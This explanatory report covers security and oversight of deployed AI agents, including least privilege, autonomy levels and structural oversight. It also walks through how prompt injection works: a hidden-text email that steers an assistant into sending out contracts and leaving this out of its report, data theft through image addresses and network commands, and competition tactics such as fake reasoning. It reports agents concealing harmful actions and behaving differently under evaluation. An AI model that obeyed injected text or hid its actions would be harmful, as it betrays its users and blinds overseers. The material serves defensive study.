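# Security weaknesses and gaps in oversight of deployed AI agents

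## What is an AI agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

An AI agent is software in which a learned model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs over several steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, but an agent can also use it to search a company's files, run code or send an email, so if the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it, the effects can extend beyond the conversation. Security concerns how outsiders exploit these abilities and what limits the damage. Oversight concerns whether the people responsible for an agent know what it is doing and can step in.

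The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom report in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations increasingly use agents in critical infrastructure and defence. They advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice doesn't rule out using agents in critical infrastructure, since a power company, for example, also has plenty of routine paperwork.

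Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the term "agent" has no rigorous, settled definition yet, and that this is in some ways a healthy sign. It was responding to a request for information in which NIST (2026) had offered a workable definition: at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The actions are discretionary because the model chooses each step based on what the last one returned. A script that emails a sales report every Monday also acts, but its programmer fixed each step in advance.

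### The parts of an agent, and one request

Suppose a firm buys an AI office assistant that can read an employee's mailbox, search the web and send email. The company that built the assistant is the developer, and the firm that uses it is the deployer.

The model at the centre of the assistant only takes in text and produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, feeds it text, runs the tool calls in the model's output and returns the results. The tools here are three functions that search the mailbox, search the web and send a message. To get into the mail account, the harness needs credentials, which are data the mail service accepts as proof of permission. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the harness adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. If the assistant opens attachments or runs code, a careful developer makes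 it do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach.

Maria, an employee, types a message asking the agent to find out whether the hotel Dana suggested for the June meeting has step-free access and to send Dana the answer.

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the developer's and the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any stored notes, and Maria's request.
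2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the mailbox search and gives the search terms.
3. The harness checks that the assistant may use this tool, presents the credential to the mail service, fetches Dana's message and adds its text to the model's input.
4. With the hotel's name now in its input, the model produces a second tool call, for a web search. The harness runs it and adds the text of the hotel's page.
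5. The model produces a third tool call, containing Dana's address and a finished reply. Depending on how the developer built the harness, it either sends the email at once or shows Maria the draft first.
6. The harness reports back that the email has gone, and the model writes Maria a closing line.

If the harness saves all this, the result is an execution trace: the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results.

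The model can act on the mailbox only by sending requests to the harness, which carries them out. The harness is therefore the natural place to enforce any rule that must always hold. The model receives Dana's email and the hotel's web page in the same stream of text as Maria's request. This makes prompt injection possible, where text from an attacker makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

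Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of AI product and outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces these with a common open standard. *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (SecurityWeek, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. The specification's overview, *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes a host, which is the AI application itself, and servers, which are small programs that each offer some tools or data. The host creates one client, or connection, per server and manages permissions, consent and the security boundaries between servers.

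In the office assistant, one server might handle the mailbox and another the web search. By design, the search server receives only what it needs and cannot read the whole conversation, so the firm that runs it should not see Maria's mail. But the host combines the results from both servers in the text that the model reads, and there the separation between servers no longer helps. The people who build and run the host have to decide which actions the model may take in response to which content. SecurityWeek reported that the July 2026 version of the protocol gives them even more of the security work.

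### From answering to acting

Without tools, a model can only list steps, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email, and the user has to carry them out. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes the user as the model's hands and reasonably complains that this wastes time. But it has one security advantage, which is that a person reads each suggestion before anything happens. That person will usually notice a suggestion that has nothing to do with the request, such as a proposal to forward the payroll file in an answer about hotel access.

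Once the harness runs the tool calls itself, that check is gone unless someone builds it back in. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe hostile text that may be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot, or at worst produce a reply that breaks the developer's content policy, but can become a command in an agent with permission to write to a database. The model and its weaknesses may be identical in both cases, so a test of the model alone cannot show how dangerous an agent is without considering what the agent can access.

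### Trust boundaries, confused deputies and least privilege

A trust boundary is a point in a system where information or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. Maria's inbox is on such a boundary because anyone can write to it. This matters little for plain text in an ordinary mail program, which displays a stranger's message and leaves Maria to decide what to make of it. With the assistant, the stranger's words enter the input from which the model produces its next tool call. The message has then crossed the boundary unchecked and reached a system with access to Maria's credentials.

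Computer scientists call the resulting failure the confused deputy problem. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns written code into runnable code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it write and the billing information was lost.

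Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is any program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file and did not have one.

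The office assistant can be misused in the same way as the compiler. An outsider who cannot log in to Maria's mailbox can still send a message to it, and if the message steers the assistant, the outsider can use Maria's access. The problem is also more fundamental than at Tymshare, where the compiler had two distinct operations and a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. The model, by contrast, receives the request, the email and the web page as one run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), suggests treating such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the underlying technology does not separate instructions from data.

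If an AI agent may always be tricked into misusing its privileges, it makes sense to limit them. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accident or error, which also applies to agents because they make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

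For Maria's request, the assistant needed to read one message, search the web and write to one person. A typical mail credential would let it read everything she has received and write to anyone. The six agencies give a similar example of excessive permission, an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Such broad permissions are granted partly for convenience, but also because it is hard to determine what an assistant needs. Saltzer and Schroeder could speak of "the job" because most programs have a fixed one, but the assistant's job changes with each request. Somebody therefore has to work out what each task requires, and if the model does it, the assistant is setting its own limits.

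The agencies use a hypothetical procurement agent to show how this goes wrong. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent performs every action under its own trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

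### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes how much an agent can do from how far it acts without its user. Its example is an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, which gives it wide autonomy and very little power. An agent that has many tools but regularly stops to ask its user has more power but less autonomy. The paper's scale measures only autonomy, by the role left to the user.

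| Level and user's role | How the office assistant would deal with Dana's email | Product or system at this level in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Maria plans the work, runs the search herself and asks for a summary or a draft when she wants one | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Maria and the assistant divide the work; she can edit its part or take over at any moment | OpenAI Operator, which used a web browser |
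| L3, consultant | The assistant does most of the work and asks Maria for her preferences; she can request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4, approver | The assistant does everything, and turns to Maria only when it is stuck or needs approval to send | Devin, a programming agent |
| L5, observer | The assistant answers Dana by itself; Maria can read the log or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a research system |

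Feng and colleagues assigned the products to these levels in June 2025, and vendors have changed their products since. An agent's level is a design decision, so a developer could move the office assistant from L5 to L4 without changing the model, by making the harness hold each outgoing email for approval.

L4 has known weaknesses. Users who see many approval requests may stop reading them, which Feng and colleagues call meaningless rubber-stamping. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, whereas the six agencies would have designers or operators decide this in advance. For Feng and colleagues, a "user" can be another AI agent, so an L4 agent in a chain of agents may have an approver and still have no person looking at its work.

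A lower level does not guarantee lower risk, so the scale is more useful for describing who is supposed to be paying attention. Feng and colleagues argue that if an L4 agent can do something harmful after one careless click, it is nearly as risky as an L5 agent that needs no click.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the L1 to L5 scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. It traces the idea of such scales to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea vehicles, and compares it with the levels for self-driving cars. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the L1 to L5 scale beside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, level 3 means the AI is a collaborator, while on the L1 to L5 scale it means the user is a consultant, so a reference to "level 3" is unclear unless it names the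 scale.

### Structural oversight

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and to give a user's instructions priority over text that appears in an email. This makes bad actions rarer, but the firm that deploys the assistant cannot know whether the model will follow its training on the next message. The six agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives, and may behave differently during an evaluation. The NCSC objects that training a model to favour instructions over data tries to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it.

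Structural oversight consists of the arrangements that do not depend on the model behaving well: limited permissions, records, a working way to stop the agent, a named responsible person and outside checks. If the assistant's credential cannot send mail outside the firm, nothing written in an email can make the assistant use it to send mail there. Such arrangements cannot prevent every error. An assistant with permission to write to Dana can still wrongly tell her that the hotel has a lift, and only a better model or close attention from Maria will prevent that.

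The agencies' guidance uses "structural" in a different sense. Its "structural risks" arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. For example, a small flaw in coordination can make several agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and one agent can take another's invented output as fact. Structural oversight may reduce these risks, but the term does not mean oversight of structural risks.

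Five questions show how much structural oversight an agent has.

*Who knows the agent exists?* Maria may have connected the assistant to her mailbox on her own initiative, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent not listed.

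An agent's credentials and harness, not the product description, determine what it may do. Overseers need to recheck its permissions because they accumulate over time. The agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is that the system should check every access for authority, which is a reason not to rely on an approval from months ago.

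*Is there a record?* An execution trace helps only if it survives and someone can read it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access and does both. The agencies therefore advise keeping agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs. Volume is also a problem, since long chains of steps produce enormous records that contain little an overseer needs.

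To stop an agent, a person needs the authority to interrupt it, a control that works, and something that prompts them to check on it in time. Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after an emergency switch is used. If someone stops the office assistant halfway through sending forty replies, some people will have an answer and others won't, and nobody can recall the emails already delivered. The agencies therefore want agents to get approval before taking actions that are hard to reverse.

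The developer, the firm or Maria could be answerable for harm the assistant causes. If the assistant works through Maria's own account, the mail system will record her as the sender of whatever it sends. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that holds an authorisation a "principal", and treated it as the unit of accountability. The agencies recommend making each agent a principal with its own cryptographic identity, so that its actions are recorded separately from hers. A separate identity shows which program acted but not who must put things right, so the agencies also ask organisations to write legal accountability and ownership of the risk into their policies.

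## How can outside text take control of an agent?

The harness first converts the instructions, requests and emails in the office assistant's input into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It produces tool calls the same way it produces ordinary sentences. Nothing in this computation enforces a difference between text the model should follow and text it should only process, and prompt injection exploits that.

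The harness labels each piece of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own earlier output or the result of a tool. But training only gives the model a tendency to prioritize Maria's instructions. It doesn't enforce a rule every time, as an operating system does when it denies access to a file. A trained model usually ignores a command in a web page, but it may follow the same command if it is worded differently.

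The difficulty begins at the first step of the computation, when the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard model uses the same embedding for a token wherever the token comes from. The word "send" has the same embedding in Maria's request and in a stranger's email, so the later layers of the network have to infer its source from context.

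Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models identify the source of a text. They put each passage of ordinary web text inside five different labels in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded the text. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool results. The style of the writing affected the models' internal activity more than the new label did. The probe still gave these messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text, depending on the model, and at most a 20 per cent probability of being tool output.

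Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, framing the same command in many different ways. The success rate rose from 2 per cent when the command registered least as user text to 70 per cent when it registered most. They used the probes on only four models, all of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may be better at distinguishing between sources of text.

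### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early large language model, was told to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction contained in it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), basing it on SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Within days, strangers had made a recruitment company's Twitter bot post a threat against the US president.

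SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the username box. If the visitor types a punctuation mark that ends the name, followed by a command of their own, the database runs that command too. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC article that describes models as confusable deputies, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

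Willison wanted the same for language models, with instructions in one field and data in another. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already had separate fields, and that injected commands in the data field still worked. Separate fields offer little protection if the model's computation mixes their contents. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

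One reason outside text can take control of an agent is that ordinary language has no formal grammar that separates commands from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that parameterised queries work because a database has a parser, a component that works out the structure of a command. In an email to Maria, "please send Anna the figures" might be a request to her, a quotation from an old message or an attack on her AI assistant, and the grammar is the same in all three cases.

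An agent also has to let data influence what it does. The hotel name in Dana's email determined the assistant's next search, whereas a username never needs to change what a database query does. Some outside text even contains instructions that the agent should follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security companies, gives the example of tool descriptions that come with MCP servers. A harness that somehow removed every instruction from outside text would therefore break legitimate uses.

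### Adversarial examples

Image-recognition networks had a related weakness years before anyone built agents on language models. A network could label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly, yet an attacker could calculate a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that made it give the wrong label. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, rarely occur by chance, so a high score on typical photographs was little evidence of how the network would perform against someone searching for failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that researchers tried to make the vision models themselves resistant, but attackers repeatedly got past the defences.

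*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) discusses earlier work in which researchers added apparently meaningless strings of tokens to harmful requests. The strings didn't change what the requests meant, but they made several language models comply with requests they had otherwise refused. A prompt injection seldom needs such strings, because an attacker can try ordinary sentences until one works. The developer has a harder job, because a command can be worded in endless ways and training can include only some of them.

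### When the attacker is not the user

In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed the text into the application or posted it to a bot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves the text where somebody else's application will retrieve it. A user of that application can then lose data without having done anything unusual. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss both as ways to make chatbots say embarrassing things.

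Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that could run searches, read and send email, and consult an address book, all with prepared content. A hostile email made it send the same injection to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding text in the code of a web page it could read. One hidden instruction was to get the user to reveal their real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's work and, on learning that the user was a journalist, asked whether they wrote under a pen name. The hidden text hadn't mentioned any of these tactics.

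Bing Chat's filter on the chat box ended the session when a user typed in a known kind of attack, but not when similar text arrived through a web page. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective inside larger programs.

### A hostile email in Maria's mailbox

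Suppose Maria repeats her hotel request to a version of the assistant that sends email without asking her first. This time, a stranger has already written to her.

1. The stranger's email looks like a newsletter about hotels for business meetings. It also contains a passage for AI assistants, in white letters on a white background, which asks for Maria's recent contracts to go to an outside address and for the final report to leave this out.
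2. Maria asks about the hotel that Dana suggested. The model produces a mailbox search, and the harness finds both Dana's message and the newsletter, since both mention hotels and June.
3. The harness labels the two messages as tool results and adds them to the model's input. So far the attacker has done nothing except send an email.
4. If the injection works, the model's next tool call is a search for contracts. The harness checks whether the assistant may search the mailbox, which it may.
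5. Another tool call sends the contracts to the outside address. The harness presents Maria's credential and the mail service accepts it.
6. The model returns to the original task. It looks up the hotel, writes to Dana, and tells Maria that Dana has her answer.

At each step, the harness checked that the assistant was allowed to use the tool, but not whether Maria had asked for the action. The assistant's closing message to Maria is accurate but incomplete. Dana has her answer, so Maria has no reason to look further.

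Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, call it concealment when an attack succeeds and the agent's final response gives the user no clue to it. They ran a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the final response hid it. Most agents keep a record of their tool calls that the user could inspect, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to check effectively. That seems right for a routine request, because Maria would have to read the whole record to find two extra steps, and she delegated the task to save time.

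The competition rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to trigger. The stranger in the example would have to guess both, though it is easy to guess that an office worker has contracts in her mailbox.

### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, takes in content an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Maria's assistant meets all three conditions, and its access to a mailbox is enough to meet the first two.

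Without any one of them, the theft fails:

- If the assistant could search the web but not the mailbox, a hostile page might still take control of it, but there would be no contracts to steal.
- If it read only documents by trusted colleagues, the stranger would have nowhere to put the injection. This assumes that nobody has broken into a colleague's account, and that the colleagues haven't pasted in text from elsewhere.
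- If it had no way to send information out, the injection could make it collect the contracts, but they would get no further than Maria's own screen.

The last condition is hard to remove. Even without an email tool, an assistant can send data out by requesting a web page, because the page's address can carry the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers that used an invisible image. The image's address contained the user's conversation, so the app sent the conversation to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. In another case, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running a common command that tests network connections. An injection could use that command to send out passwords and keys.

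Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw, from ChatGPT to Slack, and writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This stops the theft but leaves the model just as vulnerable to injection. Vendors also can't block a route that users create by combining tools from different suppliers, which MCP makes easy. Sometimes one tool is enough for an attack. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

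### Harms that need fewer conditions

Willison's conditions cover only theft, and an agent that doesn't meet them can still do damage. To delete a file, an attacker needs an agent that reads hostile text and has permission to delete, but the agent doesn't have to send anything out. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an assistant for a summary of urgent mail. A fake marketing email steers the assistant into marking a message about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

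Some attacks need only hostile text and a reader who relies on the model's answer. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results and showed how an attacker could make it hide particular sources. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. This can corrupt the recruiter's decision even if the system has no tools.

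### Can training remove the flaw?

Many security specialists regard prompt injection as a flaw in the technology itself. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called it an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Pant and colleagues offer a proof that no model of the usual design can be guaranteed to prevent every attack.

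One part of their argument concerns how well any method could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal states. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of states lie. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same states equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same state. With a TV of 0.98, even the best method would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. The error reaches zero only if the two sets don't overlap at all. At the first step they must overlap, because instructions and data share words and each word has one embedding. For the later layers, where the context has come in, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

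Another part of the argument is that training on a finite number of examples cannot certify how a model will behave on an unlimited number of rewordings. This is correct, but a model that can't be certified won't necessarily fail often. The theorem's security property is also narrower than it sounds. It requires a model to treat inputs with the same meaning alike, so a model that obeyed every command in every email, however worded, would satisfy it. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises complete protection by training alone, but it does not show how often attacks will succeed.

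The best evidence that training helps comes from recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running as a browser agent, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 4.8, to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

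These are large improvements, but 129 scenarios cannot show that a model is immune. If one attack in a hundred worked, 129 independent attempts would still all fail about 27 per cent of the time. Real attackers also keep revising their attempts until one works, as the makers of adversarial images did, rather than drawing them at random from a test set. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

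An agent's resistance to outside commands also depends on what its model has learned. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises an email as outside material, and so ignores any command in it, from one that recognises a familiar attack. The first would also resist new attacks, while the second has to be trained on each kind separately. They conclude from their probes that current defences mostly rely on familiarity. This can also hinder users, since a model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious may refuse Maria's legitimate ones. More training data doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

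Changing the model's design may separate instructions from data in a way that extra examples cannot. Zverev and colleagues propose a method called ASIDE, in which the surrounding software marks which tokens are data and the model rotates the embeddings of those tokens by a fixed amount. "Send" in an email then has a different embedding from "send" in Maria's request. They trained small models this way without showing them any attacks. On one benchmark, indirect attacks succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.7 per cent for standard models that had only labels and a written explanation of them. On another, the rate fell only from 45 to 36 per cent. Designers can therefore build in some of this separation, but many attacks still succeeded in these tests.

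Training and better designs can probably make successful injections much rarer, which may be enough for an assistant that only drafts text. A low success rate is weaker protection than it sounds for an assistant that can send contracts to strangers, because an attacker can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not apply where software outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

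## How often do attacks on agents succeed?

Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts in a given test. The test conditions can matter more than the model. The same model can have a rate of zero in one test and well over half in another, depending on what the agent does, who writes the attacks and how many tries they get. Much of the evidence comes from two public red-teaming competitions, which offered prizes for successful attacks on agents.

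### Spring 2025: 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a competition that ran on Gray Swan's website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. Each scenario gave the agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule. For example, one shopping agent had been told that its user was 14 years old, and the goal was to make it buy a gun. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

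Participants could type an attack as the user or hide it in material that the agent read, such as a log entry. Zou and colleagues found that typed attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and hidden ones 27.1 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where typed attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and hidden ones 36.8 per cent. These agents were much better at refusing a user's bad request than at ignoring a bad command in a document. Maria's office assistant has more need of the second ability, because Maria is honest but the strangers who write to her may not be.

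These percentages are shares of user sessions. The overall success rate is 12.7 per cent of sessions, but only about 3.4 per cent of all 1.8 million attempts.

The paper's best-known finding is that nearly all the agents failed in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. This comes from a second stage, in which Zou and colleagues ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single query, the attacks made models break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten queries, the rate was close to 100 per cent for most models. Every one of these attacks had already worked on some model, so the result applies to an attacker with a good collection rather than a beginner making a hundred guesses. But collections are easy to reuse. One template with a blank space for the harmful task succeeded in 58 per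 cent of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Many of the winning attacks disguised the source of their text. Some imitated the developer's standing instructions, and others imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model appeared to have considered and approved the request. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can influence a model more than the label the harness puts on it.

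### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, allowed only hidden attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The scenarios covered agents that call tools, programming agents, and agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the harmful action resembled the work the agent was already doing. For example, an injection might steer an agent fixing a bug into adding a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8 per cent), followed by screen-operating agents (3.1 per cent) and programming agents (2.5 per cent).

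In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it passed both a program that checked the agent's action and a language model that checked its final response. The language model scored the response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

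The concealment requirement lowers the reported rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, but the attack also passed the second judge in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the reported rate of 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 that share was 24 per cent, so it took the harmful action at roughly four times its reported rate of 0.5 per cent. If an assistant sends a firm's contracts to a stranger and mentions it afterwards, the firm can react sooner, but the contracts have still been leaked.

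The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Even for the most robust models, growth didn't level off, as it would have if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. But not every success necessarily exposed a new weakness. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword a successful attack slightly and score again. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this explains why successes against several models began to grow faster partway through.

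### Attacks that transfer, and capable models that fail

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks a robust model can therefore expect to break most others, but practising on a weak, free model may not help to break a robust one.

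One participant contributed all 63 versions of an attack template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that many models share in how they follow instructions.

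There is only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average (correlation −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi.

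Within Anthropic's family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at 0.5 per cent for Opus, 1.0 for the mid-range Sonnet and 1.3 for the small Haiku. Zou and colleagues had found a similarly loose connection between capability and robustness in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is, so buyers have reason to look at security results separately.

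Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants knew details that real attackers usually wouldn't, such as the identifier of an email. But the rates average the efforts of experts and beginners, so a skilled attacker could do better. Participants also had only one turn, so they could not read the agent's response and follow up.

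Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it acts. It is unclear whether this made attacks more or less likely to succeed. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 resist them, since 30 per cent of the rerun attacks worked with it and 35 per cent without. But the most successful tactic in the competition was to insert fake reasoning, and nobody yet knows how well that works on a model that is producing its own.

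### Why the two competitions do not show a trend

Hidden attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time in the first competition and 3.2 per cent in the second. The two competitions measured different things, so the drop does not mean that agents became eight times safer within a year.

| | Zou and colleagues, spring 2025 | Dziemian and colleagues, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack came from | The user's messages or material the agent read | Only material the agent read |
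| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated rule | In most scenarios, the agent took a harmful action and its final response hid it |
| Turns | One or several | One |
| What the rate divides by | User sessions | All attempts |
| Models | 22, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13, including Claude Opus 4.5 |

Requiring attacks to be concealed could alone lower the success rate by a factor of two to four. Counting attempts instead of sessions also lowers the rate, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published totals for hidden attacks.

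Running the same attacks on an older and a newer model gives a better comparison. In the reruns, 45 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Even this comparison overstates the improvement somewhat, because participants had written some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Attacks written for the target

An experiment by CAISI shows how much it matters whether attackers prepare for a particular model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how CAISI tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces and tasks from ETH Zurich. The model was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

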